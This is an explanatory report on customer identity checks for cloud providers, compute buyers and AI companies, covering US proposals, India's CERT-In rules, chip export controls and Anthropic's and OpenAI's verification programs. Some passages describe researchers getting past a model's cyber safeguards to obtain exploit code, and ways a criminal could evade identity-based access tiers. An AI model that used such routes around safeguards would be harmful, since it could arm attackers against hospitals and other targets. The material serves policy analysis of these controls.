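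Commerce considered exempting small firms but refused, because attackers could then use the exempt companies. Instead, it offered to let each provider fit its checks to its size and risks, and to let a US reseller adopt its supplier's program rather than write its own. The coalition pointed out that resellers guard their customer lists, since a supplier that learns who the customers are can approach them directly. A shared program would reduce the paperwork, but resellers could lose business if it also required them to hand over customer details.

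### Customers who leave and attackers who get through

The coalition also predicted that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States that asked for less information. People under repressive governments would have particular reason to worry, because the department's explanation includes proxy services, which may cover VPNs, among the services that need checks. These customers might have to identify themselves to use a tool they had chosen for its privacy. If attackers also left, American investigators could lose access to records they can now obtain with a US court order. Commerce was warned in 2021 that its special measures might drive business abroad. It replied that it had tried to keep costs down, but it did not estimate how many customers would leave.

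Some commenters wanted a broader rule. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major film studios, argued that it should cover web hosting and domain registration. The studios have long wanted to identify the operators of pirate websites. Commerce declined to include domain registration, but the request shows how records collected to catch hackers can attract people who want them for other purposes.

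NSTAC, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, concluded in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that the identity checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers and might cause friction with allies. The committee's members come from technology and telecommunications companies, which have a financial interest in the question because they would have to pay for the checks.

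The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the order's goal but reached a similar conclusion in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It doubted that the rule would stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that entered the networks of American utilities and other infrastructure. The group hid its traffic by sending it through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, and it had no rental account for anyone to check.

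That example shows a limit of the proposal, but many attackers rent servers, and a verified record might help trace some of them. Nobody has published a good count of attacks from US servers rented under false names, as opposed to stolen accounts or hijacked machines. Without one, neither Commerce nor its critics can say how much abuse the checks would prevent.

### Where the US rule stands

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. That removed the presidential instruction for both the reports on AI training and the specific duties for foreign resellers. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the instruction to propose identity checks for foreign customers remained in force.

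The government's publications database classifies the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) as a proposed rule. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the department has issued a final version or formally withdrawn it. In December 2024, the department issued a final rule (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024), but it concerned reviews of technology deals involving foreign adversaries. A department normally answers comments when it issues a final rule, so Commerce has not fully answered the objections filed in 2024. Its only replies are in the proposal and address comments from 2021.

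### India's order to register every customer

India avoided the problem of separating citizens from foreigners by requiring a record of every customer. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, issued its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) on 28 April 2022. Much of the document deals with incidents in general. Companies and government bodies must report an attack within six hours of noticing it. The older rule asked for reports "as early as possible", according to the Internet Society's *Internet impact Brief* (2022). They must also keep system logs for 180 days and synchronise their clocks so that investigators can put events on different machines in order.

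A single paragraph covers customer records. It requires data centres, cloud companies, VPN companies and providers of virtual private servers (rented shares of a physical machine) to record each customer's validated name, address and phone number, the dates of hire, and the network addresses the customer receives or uses. They must also keep the email address and network address used at registration, the time of registration, the customer's reason for hiring the service, and the customer's "ownership pattern".

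Providers must keep this information for five years after the customer leaves, or longer if another law requires it. If a customer rents a server for ten years, the provider must keep the sign-up details for at least fifteen.

Unlike the Indian directions, the US proposal does not have providers ask about a customer's purpose. A provider could compare the answer with the customer's later behaviour, as a bank does when it asks what an account is for. But the directions do not tell providers to do this, so an attacker may need only a plausible answer.

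Recording the IP addresses that customers receive fills a gap in the American list, but it may not be enough to trace a VPN user. Many customers share one server's address, so an investigator also needs a log of who was connected when. CERT-In includes VPN logs among the records that a company may have to keep, but only for 180 days. In the fourth year after an attack, the company might still have every customer's name but no longer have the logs needed to connect any of them to the attack.

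### The clarifications

In answers to common questions published in May 2022, CERT-In (2022) said that the VPN rule applies only to services sold to the general public, so a company that runs a VPN for its own employees need not register them. It also said that "ownership pattern" means whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, a company or something else, with brief details of its senior managers. The US proposal would require more, because a provider would look for every person holding at least a quarter of the business.

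The directions require system logs to stay in India. In the answers, CERT-In said companies may store them abroad if they can produce them within a reasonable time. It also said that companies serving Indian users from abroad must name a contact person. But by their own terms the answers have no legal force, so a company that relied on the more lenient ones would depend on CERT-In not changing its position.

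A company that disobeyed the directions risked a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), and the people responsible risked up to a year in prison. CERT-In promised to use these penalties reasonably and only for deliberate violations.

The directions were due to take effect in late June 2022. On 27 June the agency published its *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022), which gave small and medium-sized firms until 25 September to comply with all of the directions. Larger providers got the same extension only for validating names, addresses and phone numbers, and their other duties began on schedule.

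### Privacy objections and the government's answers

Indian digital-rights groups objected at once. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *CERT-In Guidelines on Cybersecurity* called on the agency to withdraw the directions, saying they raised serious concerns about state surveillance and companies keeping data longer than necessary. It also complained that CERT-In had held no public consultation. The agency said it had consulted "stakeholders" on a draft in March 2022. Both can be true, because officials can consult selected companies without publishing a draft.

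In response to privacy concerns, CERT-In said that companies would hold the data and that it would request records only case by case, after an incident. Only an officer of deputy secretary rank or higher could request logs. Banks, by contrast, send suspicious-activity reports to the government without being asked. But the directions do not require a judge's approval, and CERT-In's response does not address the risk that the stored details will be stolen.

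The five-year period also lacked a clear justification. The Leaflet, an Indian legal publication, argued that it was unclear how keeping VPN customers' details for so long would improve security. A shorter period would still help with recent attacks, and the 180-day limit on logs weakens the case for keeping names much longer.

### The VPN companies that removed their servers

The directions were hardest on companies whose main selling point was that they kept no records. The legal non-profit SFLC.in pointed out that many VPN companies had a policy of not logging customers' activity and did not ask for the details the government now wanted. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) warned in May that many providers might have to close their Indian operations or compromise their users' privacy. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior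 minister for information technology, said the same month that VPN companies unwilling to follow the rules were free to leave.

ExpressVPN announced on 2 June 2022 that it was removing its Indian servers, and Surfshark and NordVPN made similar announcements later that month. Proton VPN followed in September, as the extended deadline approached.

After leaving India, ExpressVPN still sold its service to customers there, who could use it much as before. It continued to offer "Indian" connections through servers in Singapore and Britain. These servers use network addresses registered as Indian, so websites treat the visitor as being in India.

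The withdrawals made investigations harder in at least one respect, because police could no longer seize a server in an Indian data centre or order the data centre to cooperate. They had to approach companies abroad instead, such as ExpressVPN in the British Virgin Islands and NordVPN in Panama. The loss was probably modest, because a server that kept no logs would have held little evidence anyway. CERT-In maintained that its directions covered foreign companies serving Indian users, but a company with no staff or machines in India was unlikely to comply just to avoid a $1,300 fine.

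The Indian government can also put pressure on VPN providers through app stores. In early January 2025, several VPN apps, including one from Cloudflare, disappeared from Apple's and Google's Indian app stores after a government order. Removing an app makes it harder for new customers to sign up, but it does not identify existing users.

### Whether the Indian rule has worked

No public evaluation of the customer-record rule appears to exist. A useful one would report how often CERT-In asked for records, how many of those records identified the right person, and how many investigations they helped solve. It would also have to separate the effect of customer records from that of the log and clock requirements, which began in the same year and could help investigators even if every customer stayed anonymous.

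The number of reported incidents cannot show whether India's 2022 directions reduced attacks. The directions also required companies to report attacks within six hours, so a rise in reports after 2022 might only mean that companies were disclosing more attacks. A fall would be hard to interpret too, since attackers who moved to foreign servers could still be attacking Indian targets.

The withdrawals are much better documented, but the companies that withdrew had promised anonymity and could serve India from Singapore. An Indian hosting company with a local data centre and mostly local customers cannot move so easily, and is more likely to have kept the records. If the rule has helped to trace anyone, that person most likely rented a server from such a company under a real name.

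## Customer checks for large-scale AI computing

The Indian order and the American draft cover even the smallest customers. The scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 would check only those that buy enough compute to train a frontier model, which is a model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. US export rules now also include checks aimed at large users, but they are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips rather than to catch criminals.

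### The Egan and Heim scheme

Egan and Heim proposed setting the threshold by the total number of calculations a customer's project uses. They suggested starting at the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so any customer above the threshold could afford to comply.

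A provider can work out a customer's total computation from its billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data, because it charges by the chip-hour and knows how fast each chip runs. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. That is about an eighth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4.

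Customers do not always know how much computing they will use. Egan and Heim therefore suggested warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. The provider would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without having been checked. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers use far less computing than a frontier developer. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually go through a sales team, which gives the provider time to ask questions.

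The provider would ask for more than the minimum a bank asks for. A company would supply proof of incorporation, its tax number, its governing documents and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. Key staff and beneficial owners would each give their full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. The provider would check these details against official registries, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and find out about anyone the customer was subletting it to.

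The provider would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose and keep records of large requests it had granted or refused. Egan and Heim also thought the checks could stop an AI system from renting computers to run copies of itself, which banks have never needed their checks to do. A provider that required its customer to be a genuine legal entity could turn the system away.

Providers would have to report certain customers to the government. Some of the suggested grounds are fairly clear, such as appearing on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain US goods. Others include unexplained funding, a request for far more computing than today's leading models need, and strong links to a "country of concern". A director's current post at a research institution from such a country could count as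 a link, though it would be weak evidence of wrongdoing in a field where researchers often work across borders. A report would not by itself bar the customer, but a cautious provider might refuse anyone it expected to have to report, as banks do.

Egan and Heim also drew on banking for their enforcement proposals. For more than a decade, US regulators did little to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial fines for deliberate violations and suggested rewards for employees who reported them.

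They left ordinary customers out because records on every AI project would contain too much information to be useful, and collecting them would burden the whole industry. They acknowledged that some models needing little compute already raised concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but left those to other safeguards. They did not rule out checking everyone, and suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, so that all of those customers would face a light check and the largest users a thorough one.

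### What a cloud provider can see and do

The following year, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) set out a larger role for cloud companies. Governments mostly learn about advanced AI projects from the developers, who may have reasons to withhold information. Cloud companies could give governments a second source. Heim and colleagues compare these companies to airlines, which have to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding on the government's behalf.

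Heim and colleagues describe four jobs for computing providers. A provider would protect models and data from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and in some cases enforce the rules, for instance by refusing chips to a developer that lacked a required licence. The researchers also wanted the US government to extend the planned checks on foreign customers to Americans developing frontier AI, because a dangerous model could come from a domestic company too.

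Whether this would intrude on customers depends on what the provider has to look at. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can tell how much computing a job has used and what type of job it is, mostly from information they already hold. Training a large model uses thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, while the load on a service that answers the public's questions rises and falls with demand. Patterns in chip use and network traffic may therefore distinguish the two, though the paper lists customers deliberately disguising their jobs as an unsolved problem.

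A provider cannot tell from such data what a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields a customer's data even from the machine's owner, could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

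Their privacy claim is convincing for the contents of a customer's work but weaker for usage records. A start-up may want to keep secret that it has begun training a very large model, and the biggest cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, build AI models themselves. The provider already knows about the project, but a reporting duty would also inform officials and create another copy of the records that could leak. This concern is mainly about business secrecy, and it is much smaller than the concern about collecting passports from everyone who rents a server.

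Customer checks also do not cover a developer that owns its data centre. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company's computing arm as a provider and its AI team as a customer, so that the company could not avoid the checks by calling the work internal. The company would then be checking itself, so a regulator would need some way to inspect it.

### Chip exports that depend on customer screening

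In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made customer screening a condition of some chip sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced expected refusal with case-by-case review for applications to send certain chips from the United States to China or Macau. The policy covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. One of its limits is that a chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000. TPP is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

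The exporter must show, among other things, that American buyers will not face delays and that an independent US laboratory will test each shipment. It must also describe how the recipient will screen its own customers to keep military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips over the internet. If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter must confirm that the recipient will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

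The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is based in one of them. The rule sets no minimum size for these users. The 21,000 limit applies to the processing power of each chip, however many chips the customer rents. As the rule is worded, a two-person company in Shanghai that planned to rent a single H200 would belong on the list.

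BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the exporter's certifications, but the company doing the screening is in China or Macau, where US officials have little power to inspect its records. There may also be few sales to show whether the screening works. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s by December 2026.

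### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even though shipping them to it would have required a licence. When BIS (2026) announced a new rule in November, it said that it wanted to stop such arrangements from getting around the limits on physical shipments.

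The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre giving "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule covers every company from those places, whereas Egan and Heim had proposed requiring licences for large-scale computing only for parties on the Entity List.

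The law firms describe the count slightly differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing supplied to "companies" from the listed places, which suggests adding all of them together, while Wiley refers to computing supplied to "an entity". If the total covers all such customers, ten small Chinese firms could together push a data centre over the threshold even if none of them is a large user.

Knowledge here, as in the 2024 cloud proposal, includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. For example, a server maker might sell chips to a data centre in Norway whose main tenant is a new company with a Shenzhen parent. If the sales documents point to the parent, the server maker cannot protect itself by not asking about tenants. It has to learn about its customer's customers, although the published summaries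 do not describe a fixed list of identity details to collect.

**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's chips between two connected buildings. The rule combines the computing power of sites that are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Suppose the Norwegian operator gives the Shenzhen company's subsidiary 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which total about 7.9 million TPP and fall below the limit. Adding 400 more at a linked site in Sweden would raise the total to about 14.2 million TPP, which is above the limit.

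If the operator bought its chips for a Norwegian university and later gave them to the subsidiary, that change of use could also need a licence, even though the original sale did not.

Some data centres were already serving companies from the listed places above the threshold when BIS published the rule. They must obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". Because they already have their chips, BIS's main leverage is its control over future shipments. Egan and Heim had suggested this kind of pressure as a last resort for getting other countries to follow a US scheme. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

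### The Remote Access Security Act

A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so the November rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet directly. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Senate version has both Republican and Democratic sponsors, and advised companies to expect more customer verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise concludes that the act would require more checks like those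 banks carry out.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Senate has passed the act on its own, but part of its aim may become law through the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding several chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the package contains language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, supported by Senator David McCormick, who also sponsors the Senate version of the act. It is not clear whether this language matches the act's.

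Another bill in the package, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. That could expose smuggling, but it would not identify a remote user. For example, if someone in Shenzhen rented a chip in Norway, location tracking would show only that the chip was in Norway.

### How many chips the threshold allows

Nvidia rates the most common version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,832 TPP (1,979 × 8). The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

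It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single cabinet holding 72 Blackwell chips. Each chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 40,000 TPP, which gives 2,880,000 TPP per rack. The limit is equivalent to 300 chips, so four full racks stay just under it and a fifth exceeds it.

TPP measures how fast chips can compute, while Egan and Heim wanted to count the total computation done. A customer with 760 H100s, running them at 40 per cent of their rated speed as training runs often do, would need about two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4. The November threshold would apply to that customer from the first day. It would also apply to a customer that rented the same chips only to run a finished model, a use that Egan and Heim left out of their proposal.

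### Whether a threshold answers the privacy objection

Few private individuals will come near either limit. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s would cost more than $13 million a year. Egan and Heim's scheme would be much better for privacy than a rule that covers every customer, because it would collect personal details only from the owners, directors and key staff of a few wealthy companies. Those people have probably given most of these details to a bank already.

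The same threshold excludes most of the misuse that this kind of check might otherwise help to trace. A server with eight H100s has about 127,000 TPP, or 1 per cent of the November limit, and can run many capable models. An attack system like exploit_agent uses models that are already trained, so its operators could rent a few such servers, or none if they sent their requests to an AI company, and neither threshold would apply to them. The November rule would also not cover a much bigger criminal operation if no company from a listed country was involved.

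Checks on large buyers could still help against misuse earlier, by showing a government who is building the models that attackers might later use. This benefit will last only while dangerous abilities require a great deal of compute. Egan and Heim recognised that developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and wanted the government to review the compute threshold regularly.

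A government reviewing its threshold would have to choose between checking few customers and continuing to catch models of a given ability. Suppose, as an invented rate, that the computing needed for that ability halves every year. A model that took 760 H100s to train would, three years later, need only 95 for the same length of time. If the government kept raising its threshold to follow the frontier, it would miss this model. To keep catching it, the government would have to cut the threshold to 1.5 million TPP, about half of one Blackwell rack, and university departments and ordinary start-ups might then need checks. Egan and Heim pointed out that better defences could justify a higher threshold instead, but a government would need evidence that the defences had kept pace.

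Buyers can also split their orders, which Egan and Heim compared to bank customers breaking up cash deposits to stay under $10,000. Splitting is harder for training, because developers want thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections between them, than for work that divides naturally, such as running many copies of a finished model. The November rule counts each data centre separately unless the sites are linked, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in total, without passing the limit at any of them.

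To detect a split order, a provider must recognise that several small customers are really one buyer. Egan and Heim thought providers probably did this already to stop people from evading their terms of service, and they wanted providers to compare information with one another. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. The method works only if the names match, so it would miss a buyer who used a different front company with each provider.

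To catch a buyer who splits orders, providers would need reliable ownership details for customers below the threshold. The US trade group that opposed the 2024 cloud rule argued similarly that providers would have to check every customer's nationality to find the foreign ones. Under the November rule, a data centre that wants to stay below 12,000,000 TPP has to know which of its business tenants have a parent company in a listed country. If the limit applies to those tenants' combined total, the data centre has to ask small tenants too. Asking about a parent company is less intrusive than demanding a passport, but stricter enforcement against split orders still means identifying more customers, which reduces the privacy that the threshold protects.

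## Identity checks by AI companies

An AI company can see what customers ask its models to do, so it can leave most customers unidentified and ask for an identity document only when an account or a request looks risky. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both do this, although no general law requires them to. In China, by contrast, rules in force since January 2023 require providers of AI-generated text, images and speech to verify their users' identities, for example through a phone number.

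### Anthropic's checks through Persona

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. A specialist company, Persona Identities, runs the check. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists three triggers: an attempt to use "certain capabilities", routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety or compliance measures. It does not name the capabilities. The user photographs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents.

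Persona holds the images. Anthropic's staff can open them through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy them. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them but does not give the period on its help page. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two earlier versions of the page, in which Anthropic told users that Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic set. By November Anthropic had removed that sentence and was referring to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural. The contracts may still require deletion, but Anthropic no longer states this on the page and does not name the other partners there.

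Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on 8 July. According to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, it applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business customers or developers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, shows that the policy has a new category called "Verification Data", which includes the image of the identity document and the details printed on it, the user's photo or video, a numerical template of the face, and the result of the check.

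The policy and the help page differ on when Anthropic may share this data beyond its partners. On the help page, Anthropic promises to do so only when a valid legal process requires it. Under the policy, Anthropic may give personal data to the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, stop fraud or enforce its own terms. The previous policy also allowed disclosure to help investigations, so the July change did not create this power. But a user who relies on the help page may expect more protection than the policy gives.

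When journalists noticed the change in June, Anthropic's spokesman Michael Aciman said the checks applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). This narrower description conflicts with Anthropic's help page, which still lists using certain capabilities as a trigger. Aciman did not say how many people were affected, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026).

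### OpenAI's checks on developers and security workers

OpenAI started a year earlier, in April 2025, with a status called Verified Organization, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The status unlocked advanced models for developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's. Under the current terms, set out in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may check the business, a person or both. A business gives its registered name, address and tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person shows an original government document, such as a residence permit, and may need to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to return under a second account after a ban. Anyone who fails verification keeps their existing access.

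OpenAI has a separate arrangement for cybersecurity work. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) dates its launch to 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated a high cybersecurity risk. The company now calls the arrangement Daybreak. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work, and OpenAI sets out who gets what:

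| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
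| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a further approval |

Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. Applicants describe the defensive work they want to do. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. Individuals must also pass a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026 they have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login secret stored in a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A stolen password alone is therefore not enough to use a member's privileges.

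### The same question from a researcher and an attacker

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Without joining, anyone can use Claude to review code, patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. If a user asks for malware analysis or for proof that an exploit works, Anthropic's classifiers may block the request or the answer. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that scan both for content that looks dangerous.

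Suppose a hospital hires a security researcher to test its network, while a criminal is planning to extort money from the same hospital. Both ask Claude to write code proving that an intruder could exploit a flaw in the hospital's login server. The requests are identical, so the classifier blocks both. The researcher applies to the program, naming an employer and describing the contract. Once Anthropic approves the application, the researcher asks again and gets the code. To get the same code, the criminal would have to invent a convincing career, take over an approved account, or use an open-weight model, which has no account to check.

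Approval does not remove every restriction. In a September email to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of a user's status. It would therefore refuse both an approved researcher and a criminal who asked for a program to encrypt a hospital's files.

The process can be quick for people with a public record. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked and Anthropic approved about three hours later. The newsletter infers from early approvals that Anthropic looks for published work, credited discoveries and a link to a specific organisation.

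Tiers are useful because they let a company approve some users and refuse others. In an invented example, 990 defenders and ten criminals ask for exploit code. Without identity checks, the company must either help all thousand or refuse them all. If it checks identities and approves 600 defenders and one criminal, it refuses nine criminals but also 390 defenders. A tiered system can therefore fail by excluding defenders as well as by letting attackers in. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse and says that they work alongside its other safeguards.

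The unrestricted level has a gap too. Anyone may ask Claude to look for flaws in "their own" code, but the source code of PHP and much other widely used software is public. An attacker can copy it and claim to maintain it. The classifier might still block a later request for a working exploit, but the attacker may already know where the flaw is.

### The June 2026 order on nationality

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict access to two Anthropic models by nationality. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

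On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

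The document checks that Anthropic had introduced in April could not have solved this problem overnight. They applied to only a few uses, and a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. A passport can mislead, because US export rules do not normally treat lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. A Brazilian engineer with a US green card would count as American under these rules but would show a Brazilian passport. The cloud companies that objected to the 2024 customer-identification proposal had faced the same difficulty in telling Americans from foreigners.

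The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of laws on the transfer of sensitive technology, because it covered merely using a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the order, so outside lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's description. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig nevertheless advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls based on users' nationality.

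Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore access to the Mythos model for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on the Fable model, and Anthropic reopened it to users worldwide on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Its published list of measures includes no identity or nationality check for Fable users.

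The government accepted tighter limits on what the public model would answer instead of limits on who could use it. Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which affects honest users of every nationality. A nationality check might have achieved little, because every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, a foreign attacker barred from Fable could have got the same code from another model.

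### Faces and passports held by a contractor

Some users distrust Persona because one of its investors is Founders Fund, a venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel that has also invested in Anthropic. Thiel's indirect stake is not evidence that he can see users' passports. When users of the chat service Discord made the same complaint earlier, Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said that Thiel does not sit on Persona's board, advise the company or take part in its decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

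The risk of theft is a better reason to worry. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that Discord had dropped Persona and that about 2,500 Persona files had been exposed online. Those files contained website code rather than customers' documents, so the exposure was far less harmful than a leak of face images would be. In the forum post *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a Taiwanese developer describes using Persona to verify an OpenAI account. If Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on Persona, a single break-in could affect customers of both.

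Anthropic says that Persona encrypts the data, that contracts limit its use, and that Anthropic does not train models on it. Encryption protects data on stolen disks and in intercepted messages, but it would not have stopped the bribed support staff at Coinbase, who could already open customers' records. Prompt deletion would limit the damage a bribed employee could do, but Anthropic's help page gives no retention period. Illinois law requires companies that hold face templates to publish a schedule for destroying them. Companies must destroy the templates once the original purpose is met or within three years of their last dealings with the person, whichever comes first.

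### Users whom the checks shut out

The Taiwanese developer's OpenAI account was in English and their identity card was in Chinese, so the system reported a mismatch and locked the form. The developer changed the account name to match the English name on a passport but could not try again, and support sent what looked like automated replies. OpenAI currently does not override results manually or explain individual decisions, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says it cannot make exceptions. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who have used them up.

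OpenAI also requires a document from a country on its supported list. A participant in the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy* noted that Russia is not among the countries where developers may use OpenAI's models. A Russian programmer in Berlin might get through with a German residence permit, but one in Moscow has no such option, even if their work is harmless. Anthropic also has location limits, and in June it listed opening an account from an unsupported place among the reasons it might ban someone after verification.

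Independent security researchers complained in April that Claude was interrupting legitimate work. Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. If the system had flagged an earlier message as a violation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start again. Anthropic points them to the Cyber Verification Program and, once they have joined, to a form for reporting mistaken blocks. According to its help page on cyber safeguards, the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans are limited to one of three tiers, Defense Access. Companies on its Enterprise plan or developer platform can apply for all three.

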